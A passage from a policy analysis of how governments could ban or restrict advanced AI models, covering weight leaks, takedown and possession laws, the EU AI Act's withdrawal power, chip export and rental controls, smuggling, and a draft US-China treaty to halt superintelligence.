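Even a developer that never published its model would find it hard to prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer might also be able to secretly extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware, even if tamper-proof logs covered the whole training run.

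The hardware needed to run a model limits its use much more than the size of the file does. To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for the terabyte model. The server costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a customer could rent one for $24 an hour, at $3 per chip.

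The table shows how many servers different users would need, assuming each server generates 5,000 tokens a second in total and each person or AI agent needs 50.

| Use | Tokens per second | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50 | 1 |
| 700 agents working non-stop | 35,000 | 7 |
| 10 million people, each using 10,000 tokens a day | 1.2 million | About 230 |

A commercial service for ten million people would need more than 1,800 chips, even without spare capacity for busy hours, so it would be hard to hide. Running 700 agents, the number that reportedly attacked Hugging Face, would take only 56 chips and about $4,000 a day. A single user might not need a server, because two linked desktop computers with very large memories could run the model slowly if each parameter were stored in half a byte. That would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

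### Whom each legal tool reaches

| Tool | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | The developer, before it publishes | Thieves, leakers and people who already have a copy |
| Takedown order | Hosting sites, app stores, search engines | People who share files directly with one another |
| Possession offence | Anyone in the country who keeps a copy | People the police have no reason to search |
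| Duty on cloud providers | People who rent chips | People who own their chips |
| Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | The model's provider | Most people who repost, modify or privately run it |

A ban on release is the easiest of these to enforce, since only the developer has the file. But trusted outsiders can leak a model that its developer never meant to publish. In January 2024 an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral put a version of it online.

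A takedown order needs a legal ground. Developers have used copyright, because under American law a host avoids liability if it promptly removes material after a complaint from the owner. Copyright is a poor basis for a ban, because lawyers disagree about whether it protects weights, since software calculates them, and a developer that wanted its model to spread would not complain. A statute should instead give a public authority its own power to order removal. Existing laws on other material set very short deadlines. Hosts in the EU have one hour to remove terrorist content after an official order, and American platforms have 48 hours to remove intimate images after a valid request from the victim.

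Regulators can also press the companies that help people find a banned product. On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban on "nudification" systems took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It made the requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because the AI Act's ban applies to the apps' suppliers and users, not to the app stores that list them.

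Possession offences apply to far more people. Britain's planned offence for abuse-image generators would cover possession. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a broader precedent, punishes possession of a record likely to be useful to a terrorist with up to 15 years in prison, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Police usually find a file only after they seize a computer for some other reason, so a possession offence would rarely lead them to an unknown owner. It would help them prosecute a suspect they already had and would frighten companies into deleting their copies.

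A legislature that banned possession of a previously legal model would have to give people time to delete it. S. 5493's ban on *acquiring* a superintelligent system might not apply to someone who downloaded one before the law took effect, and the US Constitution bars Congress from punishing that download retroactively. Congress could still ban keeping the file from then on, but it would have to write that ban explicitly into the law.

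Cloud providers could look for banned models by comparing the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of customers' files with those of the models, as many companies do to find known images of child abuse. But changing one parameter changes the hash, and customers can encrypt their files. A more practical rule would require anyone who rents more than, say, 40 chips for running models to declare which model they are using. This would cover the 700 agents but not a customer with one server. A false declaration would be an offence, which prosecutors could prove fairly easily.

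### The EU's power to withdraw a model

*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover, the limit for general-purpose models.

The Commission has to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level before it can require measures to reduce that risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes removal as the most extreme response to noncompliance or serious systemic risk, and an EU court would probably expect similarly serious reasons for it, because a milder measure might be enough. The Commission can also negotiate first. If the provider of a model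 with systemic risk commits to reducing the risk, the Commission may make those commitments binding and close the case.

A provider can easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers by no longer serving European customers. It is unclear what a recall of an open-weight model would require. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, defines recall only for AI *systems*, not models, as "any measure aiming to achieve" the system's return or the end of its use. The 2026 amendments did not change that wording, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. If a court applied the definition to models, a provider might comply by deleting its download page and asking users to stop using the model, even if they all ignored the request.

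Other definitions narrow the power further. Supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only "in the course of a commercial activity", so a hobbyist who reposts the weights is probably not covered. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which almost no fine-tuner does. The Act also excludes research on models before they reach the market, so the Commission probably can't use Article 93 against a model that is still in the laboratory. But the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), so the Commission can still act against a provider that releases such a model under an open licence.

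The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release, while more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. On 11 September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

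In late November the Commission was still collecting facts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that officials had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have urged European leaders to take every available follow-up step, including removal from the market. As of 4 December, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model.

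### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak of model weights shows how little a takedown can do once a file is circulating. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, on 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the four models would total about 236 gigabytes, which would take half an hour to download on the connection in the earlier example.

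The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so no central host can delete it. CyberScoop reports that the model was soon easy to find through several such links, and that one person asked Meta to post a link on the company's own page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Meta had more success with websites. In a notice quoted by Vice, it asked for a copy to be removed as an "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". In a complaint of 20 March, which GitHub published, Meta (2023) accused the site of hosting material or helping people download it. GitHub applied the complaint to a network of 403 repositories, or project folders, because Meta had alleged that most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the original did. An official with a similar power could therefore clear a large site quickly, but people could still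 get the model from one another.

In June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who later wrote a bill to make AI testing compulsory, questioned Meta about the leak of its LLaMA model. By then, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford had fine-tuned it for less than $600. In July, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download.

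Meta could rely only on copyright and a licence, and nobody risked prison by keeping a copy. A criminal ban would probably have deterred more companies and universities, and it might also have deterred the leaker, who was breaking only a contract. But a developer can lose control of a file even without a leak. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had skipped a required test. Users had already downloaded it and posted new copies, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. A regulator is unlikely to act faster than a developer trying to withdraw its own model.

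### Encryption and Tornado Cash

Governments have tried to restrict dangerous software before. Until the late 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991, the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, and copies quickly reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters later printed PGP's source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

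Large companies obeyed the rules, and their customers got weaker products. Netscape gave foreign users a version of its web browser with 40-bit keys instead of 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has only

2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion

possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying them on about 120 computers. The controls therefore reduced strong encryption among ordinary foreign users for several years, but did little against anyone willing to look for PGP. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, after lawsuits that treated code as speech and years of complaints from industry.

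The Biden administration applied a similar control to AI in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted weights that anyone could already download. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, before most of it took effect.

Tornado Cash is a closer parallel to an open-weight model because nobody can switch it off. Its programs on the Ethereum blockchain mix many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion. That figure was the total that had passed through the service, including legitimate users' funds.

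Americans could no longer legally use Tornado Cash, its website went offline, and the companies that most people relied on to connect to Ethereum blocked it. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that the money flowing in fell by 68% over the next 30 days. But the programs kept running, and press reports based on blockchain data put deposits in the first half of 2024 at nearly $2 billion, well above the total for all of 2023. The North Korean hackers had moved to another mixer, and when American authorities shut that one down, they went back to Tornado Cash.

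The sanctions also failed in court. The law behind them let the president block foreign "property", but the Fifth Circuit held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that the programs no one could alter were not property, because nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A drafter can avoid the problem in *Van Loon* fairly easily by forbidding acts instead of targeting the software. A statute that makes it an offence to host, supply or run a listed model applies whether or not anyone owns the model. The court's decision depended on the wording of a 1977 law, and the judges said that updating it was a job for Congress.

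### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's brief block of ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest thing to an experiment in banning a chatbot. Italy's data protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, and from 1 April people in Italy could not access the service normally. OpenAI restored access in late April after responding to the authority's concerns.

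Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the public activity of more than 36,000 GitHub users. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain, from 27 to 30 March and again from 3 to 6 April. Their method, difference-in-differences, estimates the effect of the block as

(Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before).

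If all four countries would otherwise have changed in the same way, this removes the effect of anything that influenced them equally, such as the approach of Easter.

Overall, the block made no clear difference to how much people produced. On an average day, 23.1% of the users recorded some productive activity. The estimated effect was an increase of 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −0.9 to 2.1. Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, did somewhat more, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or had distracted them. But Italians closed fewer GitHub "issues", which record bugs and other tasks. The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%.

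People who cite the block as proof of economic damage often rely on *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that output fell by around 50% in the first two working days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and the paper's broader measures of output showed no significant fall. The 2024 version replaces that paper and doesn't repeat the claim.

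They also looked for signs that people were getting around the block, using other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. By that comparison, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose on the first working day by 52 points on Google's scale, which measures search interest relative to its peak. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9% over the week, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

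Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on ChatGPT use or VPN connections, so their study can't show how many people stopped using ChatGPT. GitHub's coding assistant, which also relied on OpenAI's models, was still available, so programmers had a good substitute. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. A block might therefore stop a bank's employees at the office but hardly inconvenience them at home.

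### Ordinary users and determined ones

The encryption controls and the sanctions on Tornado Cash affected ordinary users much more than people with a strong reason to evade them. The Italian searches suggest that some ordinary users will also make a modest effort to evade a ban. How well a ban works therefore depends on who would cause the catastrophe.

Suppose 100,000 companies are running a model that might escape their control, and each has the same small chance of causing a disaster. If a ban persuades 95% of them to stop, it removes about 95% of the risk, even though 5,000 companies are breaking the law. But suppose the danger comes from 20 people who want to make a biological weapon. A ban that stops every legitimate biologist but only two of the 20 removes about 10% of the risk, along with most of the model's benefits.

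A ban could prevent some attacks even after copies of the model exist, provided that easier tools weren't just as good. Many would-be attackers are impatient or not very skilled, and some would give up if they had to find a working copy, rent a server without attracting attention and get the software running.

### How long a ban on one closed model would last

If a government banned a single closed model and its developer obeyed, people could still get the same capability once an open-weight model caught up. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. Britain's AI Security Institute puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

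If open models catch up L months after the closed model's release, and the ban takes effect d months after it, the ban withholds the capability for

L − d months.

A ban imposed on the day a model is released would withhold it for four to seven months. If the authorities took three months to impose the ban, it would withhold the model for only one to four months. Even three months seems optimistic, because nearly three months after sending its first requests under the AI Act, the Commission was still asking companies what had happened.

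These are averages, and the gap for one dangerous capability could be different. Open-weight developers may remove hazardous material from their training data, which would make the gap longer. They also often train on the answers of closed models, so removing a closed model early might slow them down. But if another company released an equally capable closed model the following week, the ban would barely delay access to the capability. A government that wants a longer delay has to ban the capability in all models, not just one company's.

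A few months can still be valuable, because software companies could use them to find and fix weaknesses that the model is good at exploiting. That time would be much less useful against a new virus. Covid-19 vaccines were developed quickly, yet the first approval of a fully tested one came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

### Banning a model before release, and the case for open weights

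Barnett wants governments to restrict training because copies of a model are so hard to contain. Even if a company kept a dangerous model to itself, he thinks the authorities would have to watch for theft, and they might be too late to catch a copy already stolen. If a limited group received the weights, officials might stop the weights from spreading further, but would struggle to verify that they had.

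That argument is very strong for public release but weaker for training, because companies have kept many valuable models on their own servers for years without any known public leak. LLaMA leaked after Meta sent it to outside researchers, and Mistral's model leaked after a customer received it. A developer that shares its weights with nobody has a lower risk of leaks, though a foreign intelligence service might try harder to steal a superintelligent system than anyone has tried to steal a chatbot. Whether to forbid training as well depends mainly on whether the model could do catastrophic harm before its release.

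The case for delaying an open release is that a government can end a delay but can't undo a release. Suppose a month of open access is worth b to society and testing takes m months. The model has a probability p of being dangerous, the tests have a chance q of detecting it, and a dangerous release would cause damage D. Waiting is worthwhile if

p × q × D > m × b.

If open access is worth $200 million a month, delaying it for three months of testing costs $600 million. If testing would catch half of dangerous models and a dangerous model would cause $100 billion in damage, the delay is worth its cost when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1.2%. That probability is surely far lower for a harmless writing assistant, but it could easily be higher than 1.2% for a model that has already helped beginners with laboratory work on viruses.

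Open weights have benefits that a ban would remove even if the model turned out to be harmless. Outside researchers can fine-tune an open-weight model to look for hidden abilities, which a company may not let them do with a closed one. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a user in a poor country doesn't depend on an American company that may raise its prices or cut off access. Wider access also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control the technology.

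Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure the *marginal* risk of open models, the danger they add beyond what people can already do with the internet and closed models. They found that most research had not done so. That July, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them yet. These conclusions were reasonable for the models of the time, and the LLaMA leak caused no known catastrophe. But marginal risk can rise quickly as models improve, and thousands of people may already have copies of a model by the time an attack proves it is dangerous.

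It may also be possible to publish a capable model without the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and nobody knows whether the method would work on a much larger model that can deduce what its developer left out. A regulator could reasonably allow the release of a filtered model after testers had tried and failed to restore the knowledge.

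## Developers and data centres that move abroad

A national ban applies only within the country's borders unless its drafters extend it, so a developer that objects to it can look for a country without one. The company, its data centres or its researchers could move abroad, and the lead in AI could pass to a foreign rival even if no American company moved. Critics tend to treat these four possibilities as a single danger, but a law that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

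### What can move, and how quickly

A small company can change its legal home in months. Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's government then began reviewing the sale, so the move hadn't entirely freed the company from Chinese oversight. Manus relied on other developers' models and owned no large data centres. OpenAI or Anthropic would find leaving much harder, because most of their investors, staff and chips are in the United States.

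The evidence about computing is better. After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the best American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy those chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries.

China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining shows how fast miners can move existing machines abroad. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from 44% in May to almost nothing in July, while the American share roughly doubled to 35% between April and August. By September, China's share had risen back above a fifth, apparently because some miners had resumed in secret. These estimates rely on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Mining machines are much easier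 to relocate than AI chips, which need fast connections to one another and heavy-duty cooling.

Researchers can respond to a ban by moving abroad. The stem-cell biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge in 2001, when American politicians were restricting funding for his field, but few colleagues followed him. AI researchers may be more mobile. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Nobody knows how many would leave because of a ban.

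Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Overtaking could take longer than catching up, because a company that is behind can copy published methods and train on the answers of the leader's models.

Chips and the factories that make them are the hardest inputs to move. Most advanced AI chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Model weights, however, fit on a hard drive, and experts take their knowledge with them when they move. Governments therefore have more control over hardware, and over developers' access to domestic customers, than over information.

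### Laws that follow the product or the person

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based or trained the model. It also covers foreign suppliers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to obey the Act to keep its European customers.

A company willing to give up its EU customers can ignore the EU AI Act. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable Llama models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A developer that wanted superintelligence for its own use wouldn't need to sell anything, and Europeans would still be exposed to any catastrophe the system caused.

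Regulators can also find it impossible to collect a fine from a foreign company. Clearview AI, an American company, scraped billions of photos of faces from the internet, and regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined it about €90 million in total under data protection law. Clearview has no European office, disputes that the law applies to it, and does not appear to have paid.

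Criminal law can instead apply to people who move abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that American courts must presume a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The federal offence on biological weapons expressly covers acts abroad by or against Americans, and an AI ban could copy that clause.

Such laws can work against individuals. Virgil Griffith, an American programmer, gave a talk about cryptocurrency in North Korea in 2019 and was sentenced to more than five years in prison for conspiring to violate sanctions. But the FBI arrested him in the United States, at Los Angeles airport. Extradition treaties usually cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries, so a researcher who moved to a country without a ban would be fairly safe while staying there.

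A law limited to citizens would also miss many important researchers. In October 2022 the United States restricted "US persons", a term that includes permanent residents, from helping to produce advanced chips in China. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. Large employers will probably obey such a rule quickly, but a foreign researcher who gives up US residence is no longer subject to it.

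### Export controls on weights and chips

The Biden administration's control on model weights, announced in January 2025, applied to some weights produced abroad if the developer had used American chips, so training a model in another country wouldn't necessarily have avoided it. The use of American chips is probably the best available basis for applying a national ban abroad, since most frontier developers rely on them.

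The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of it took effect, so it was never tested. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed the weights control and its foreign reach in a new rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American developer can now send secret weights to a subsidiary in most countries without the licence the old rule would have required, although sanctions and controls on weapons-related uses still apply.

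The new rule concentrates on rented computing. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is

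12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days, so 758 chips would finish it in just over a year. A Chinese company could stay below the limit and still complete a run large enough to fall under the pause in S. 5493, the Sanders and Casar bill. It could also rent from several sites, but the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share a workload, so splitting one training run among them might not keep the company below the limit.

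Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers an intermediary in another country that trains models for a Chinese company. It applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such a customer. Operators that already do so have until 17 February 2027, a 90-day period, to get a licence. BIS can cut off future chips to an operator that ignores the rule, which may be more effective than imposing a fine it cannot collect.

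None of this would stop an American developer from moving its training abroad. BIS now requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if the exporter files monthly reports, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). OpenAI could build a data centre in Malaysia and train there. It would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore to escape an American ban. Congress could go further and license exports only to data centres that agree not to host forbidden training for anyone. That would be more precise than Sanders's data-centre bill, which would block exports to any country without comparable laws.

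Congress should also put the power over rented computing into a statute. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS now claims that its rules have prohibited renting computing capacity to Chinese companies since 2023. A judge might well disagree, although Congress has exempted export controls from the usual method of challenging regulations.

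American policy on direct chip sales is looser than the rental rule might suggest. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered licences for sales of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule caps shipments at half the volume sold in the United States. If BIS granted the licences, a Chinese developer could legally buy enough chips under that cap for a very large training run.

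Some members of Congress want to be able to block such sales. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review chip exports much as it reviews arms sales. The Senate version went to the banking committee on 30 April (LegiScan, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026). Both bills will expire when this Congress ends in January unless they pass first.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. In June 2025, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. Proven cases are smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced one involving at least $160 million worth of chips, or roughly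 5,000 at $30,000 each. These figures predate the 2026 rules, which may have reduced smuggling by allowing some sales or increased it by restricting rentals.

Even at the low estimate, there are enough smuggled chips to weaken a ban on training, because 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations in a month. However, someone would have to assemble them in one place or connect them well, and smugglers have often sold chips in small batches to many buyers.

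Enforcement also depends on officials acting on what they know. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026), relaying a report in The National, says that several US agencies wanted to list Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, as a suspected smuggler. Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning in May about the company. The suspicion remains unproven. Foreign governments may also help with enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

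### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Export controls can slow a foreign developer, but they cannot make its government adopt a ban. The most detailed proposal for a joint ban is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft treats anyone who trains above its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. An inspector would only have to prove how much computing power the developer had used.

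| Operations | Training a new model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval | No approval |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | Same |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Same | Prohibited |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train a new model of that size, although people could keep using the existing one. For light users the treaty would be more generous than S. 5493. If the university in the earlier example fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens of medical notes, it would use

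6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^8 ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 operations,

a fortieth of the level at which it would need approval.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would search for existing chips, because each government would suspect the other of not declaring them all. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to the chips.

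Sixteen unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but only 18 days to pass 10^22, where approval becomes compulsory. For small runs between those levels, enforcing the treaty would have to depend on informants and on developers' willingness to obey.

The draft would also restrict research that could lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Gradual efficiency gains erode any compute limit, and a single invention can cause a sudden jump in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the computing needed by a factor of seven. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but that is still a lot of people for governments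 to monitor.

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which both had to agree. A technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days without the council's consent. The council would also approve surprise inspections, so under that article alone, either government could apparently veto an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly compensates by supporting each country's independent intelligence gathering.

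Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not have AI chips or the means to make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. This seems to include sabotage and might include military force. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The United States and China, which can both veto Council decisions, could seek that authorisation together, but bombing a country that had never accepted the treaty could start a war.

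Scher and colleagues concede many of the treaty's drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, although the draft's supporters think an uncontrolled race is more likely to end in authoritarian rule. A country could also leave the treaty and resume training quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will, and therefore propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later.

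### What weapons inspectors can count

The draft borrows heavily from arms control, where treaties have worked best when inspectors had something to count.

| Agreement | What inspectors can count | Inspection | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Uranium and plutonium | Routine, by the International Atomic Energy Agency | Four states with weapons outside the treaty, including one that left |
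| New START (US and Russia, expired 2026) | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Up to 18 short-notice visits a year | Both sides met the limits; inspections stopped in 2020 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stockpiles and factories | Routine, plus challenge inspections | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria hid some |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing | None | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
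| Proposed AI treaty | Chips and training runs | Continuous at large sites | Not in force |

Chips are most like uranium and plutonium, because few factories can make them and a dangerous project needs a lot of them. The nuclear agency plans its inspections around the amount of material that could make one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, and the agency tries to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. AI inspectors would have less time and could not rely on occasional visits, because a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in three days. Unlike plutonium, chips are also ordinary commercial goods, with millions in use.

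Controlling model weights is more like controlling biological weapons. A small sample of a pathogen can be grown into a large supply, the same research can serve medical or military purposes, and violators can easily hide the evidence. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it wouldn't detect violations and would expose companies' secrets. AI developers will make both arguments. A treaty therefore has a reasonable chance of controlling large training runs as long as they require a lot of hardware that inspectors can count, but a much poorer chance of controlling finished models.

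Even good inspection rights help only if governments use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

### Whether a ban would hand China the lead

At the United Nations in September, Trump argued against halting AI development by saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. If the United States banned training advanced models and China did not, China could have better models than the United States within a year, along with the military and economic power they bring.

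The objection that developers will move abroad is much stronger against a broad pause than against a narrow ban. A country loses little by banning the release of a model that helps beginners make viruses. Its government could keep studying the model, and foreign companies would gain few customers by selling a similar one.

For superintelligence, the answer depends on how dangerous each government thinks it is. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it costs 100, and a catastrophe costs each country 1,000. If one country builds superintelligence alone, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If both race, haste raises it to 20%, and each is equally likely to win. The first country's average results would be:

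| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country stops | 0 | −235 |
| Country races | −65 | −200 |

On these invented numbers, the critics are right that stopping alone is worse than racing. But if the rival stops, the country does better by stopping too, so neither would have a reason to break a deal that it could verify. That changes if the danger is smaller. Racing against a rival that has stopped pays if

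100 × (1 − p) > 1,000 × p,

where p is the chance of catastrophe, which means whenever p is below about 9%. A leader who puts the danger at 1% would sign a treaty only to slow the other side. Steps that persuade both governments the danger is real, such as sharing the results of safety tests, could therefore matter as much as inspections.

Supporters of acting first hope that one country's ban would make international agreement easier. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up American biological weapons, and the treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Nixon's decision arguably did little to weaken the United States, because it still had nuclear weapons, whereas a country that gave up advanced AI would have no obvious substitute. A short pause would be a smaller sacrifice. If the United States leads China by six months,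 it could stop for two and resume if China did not respond.

A conditional ban avoids even that drawback. Congress could pass a ban that takes effect when China adopts a comparable one and accepts inspections. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that similarly depended on what other countries did. But the condition might never be met. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and still isn't in force. A drafter should name only the countries that could build superintelligence soon, and should not let a president who opposes the ban decide alone whether those countries have met the condition.

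### Talks between Washington and Beijing

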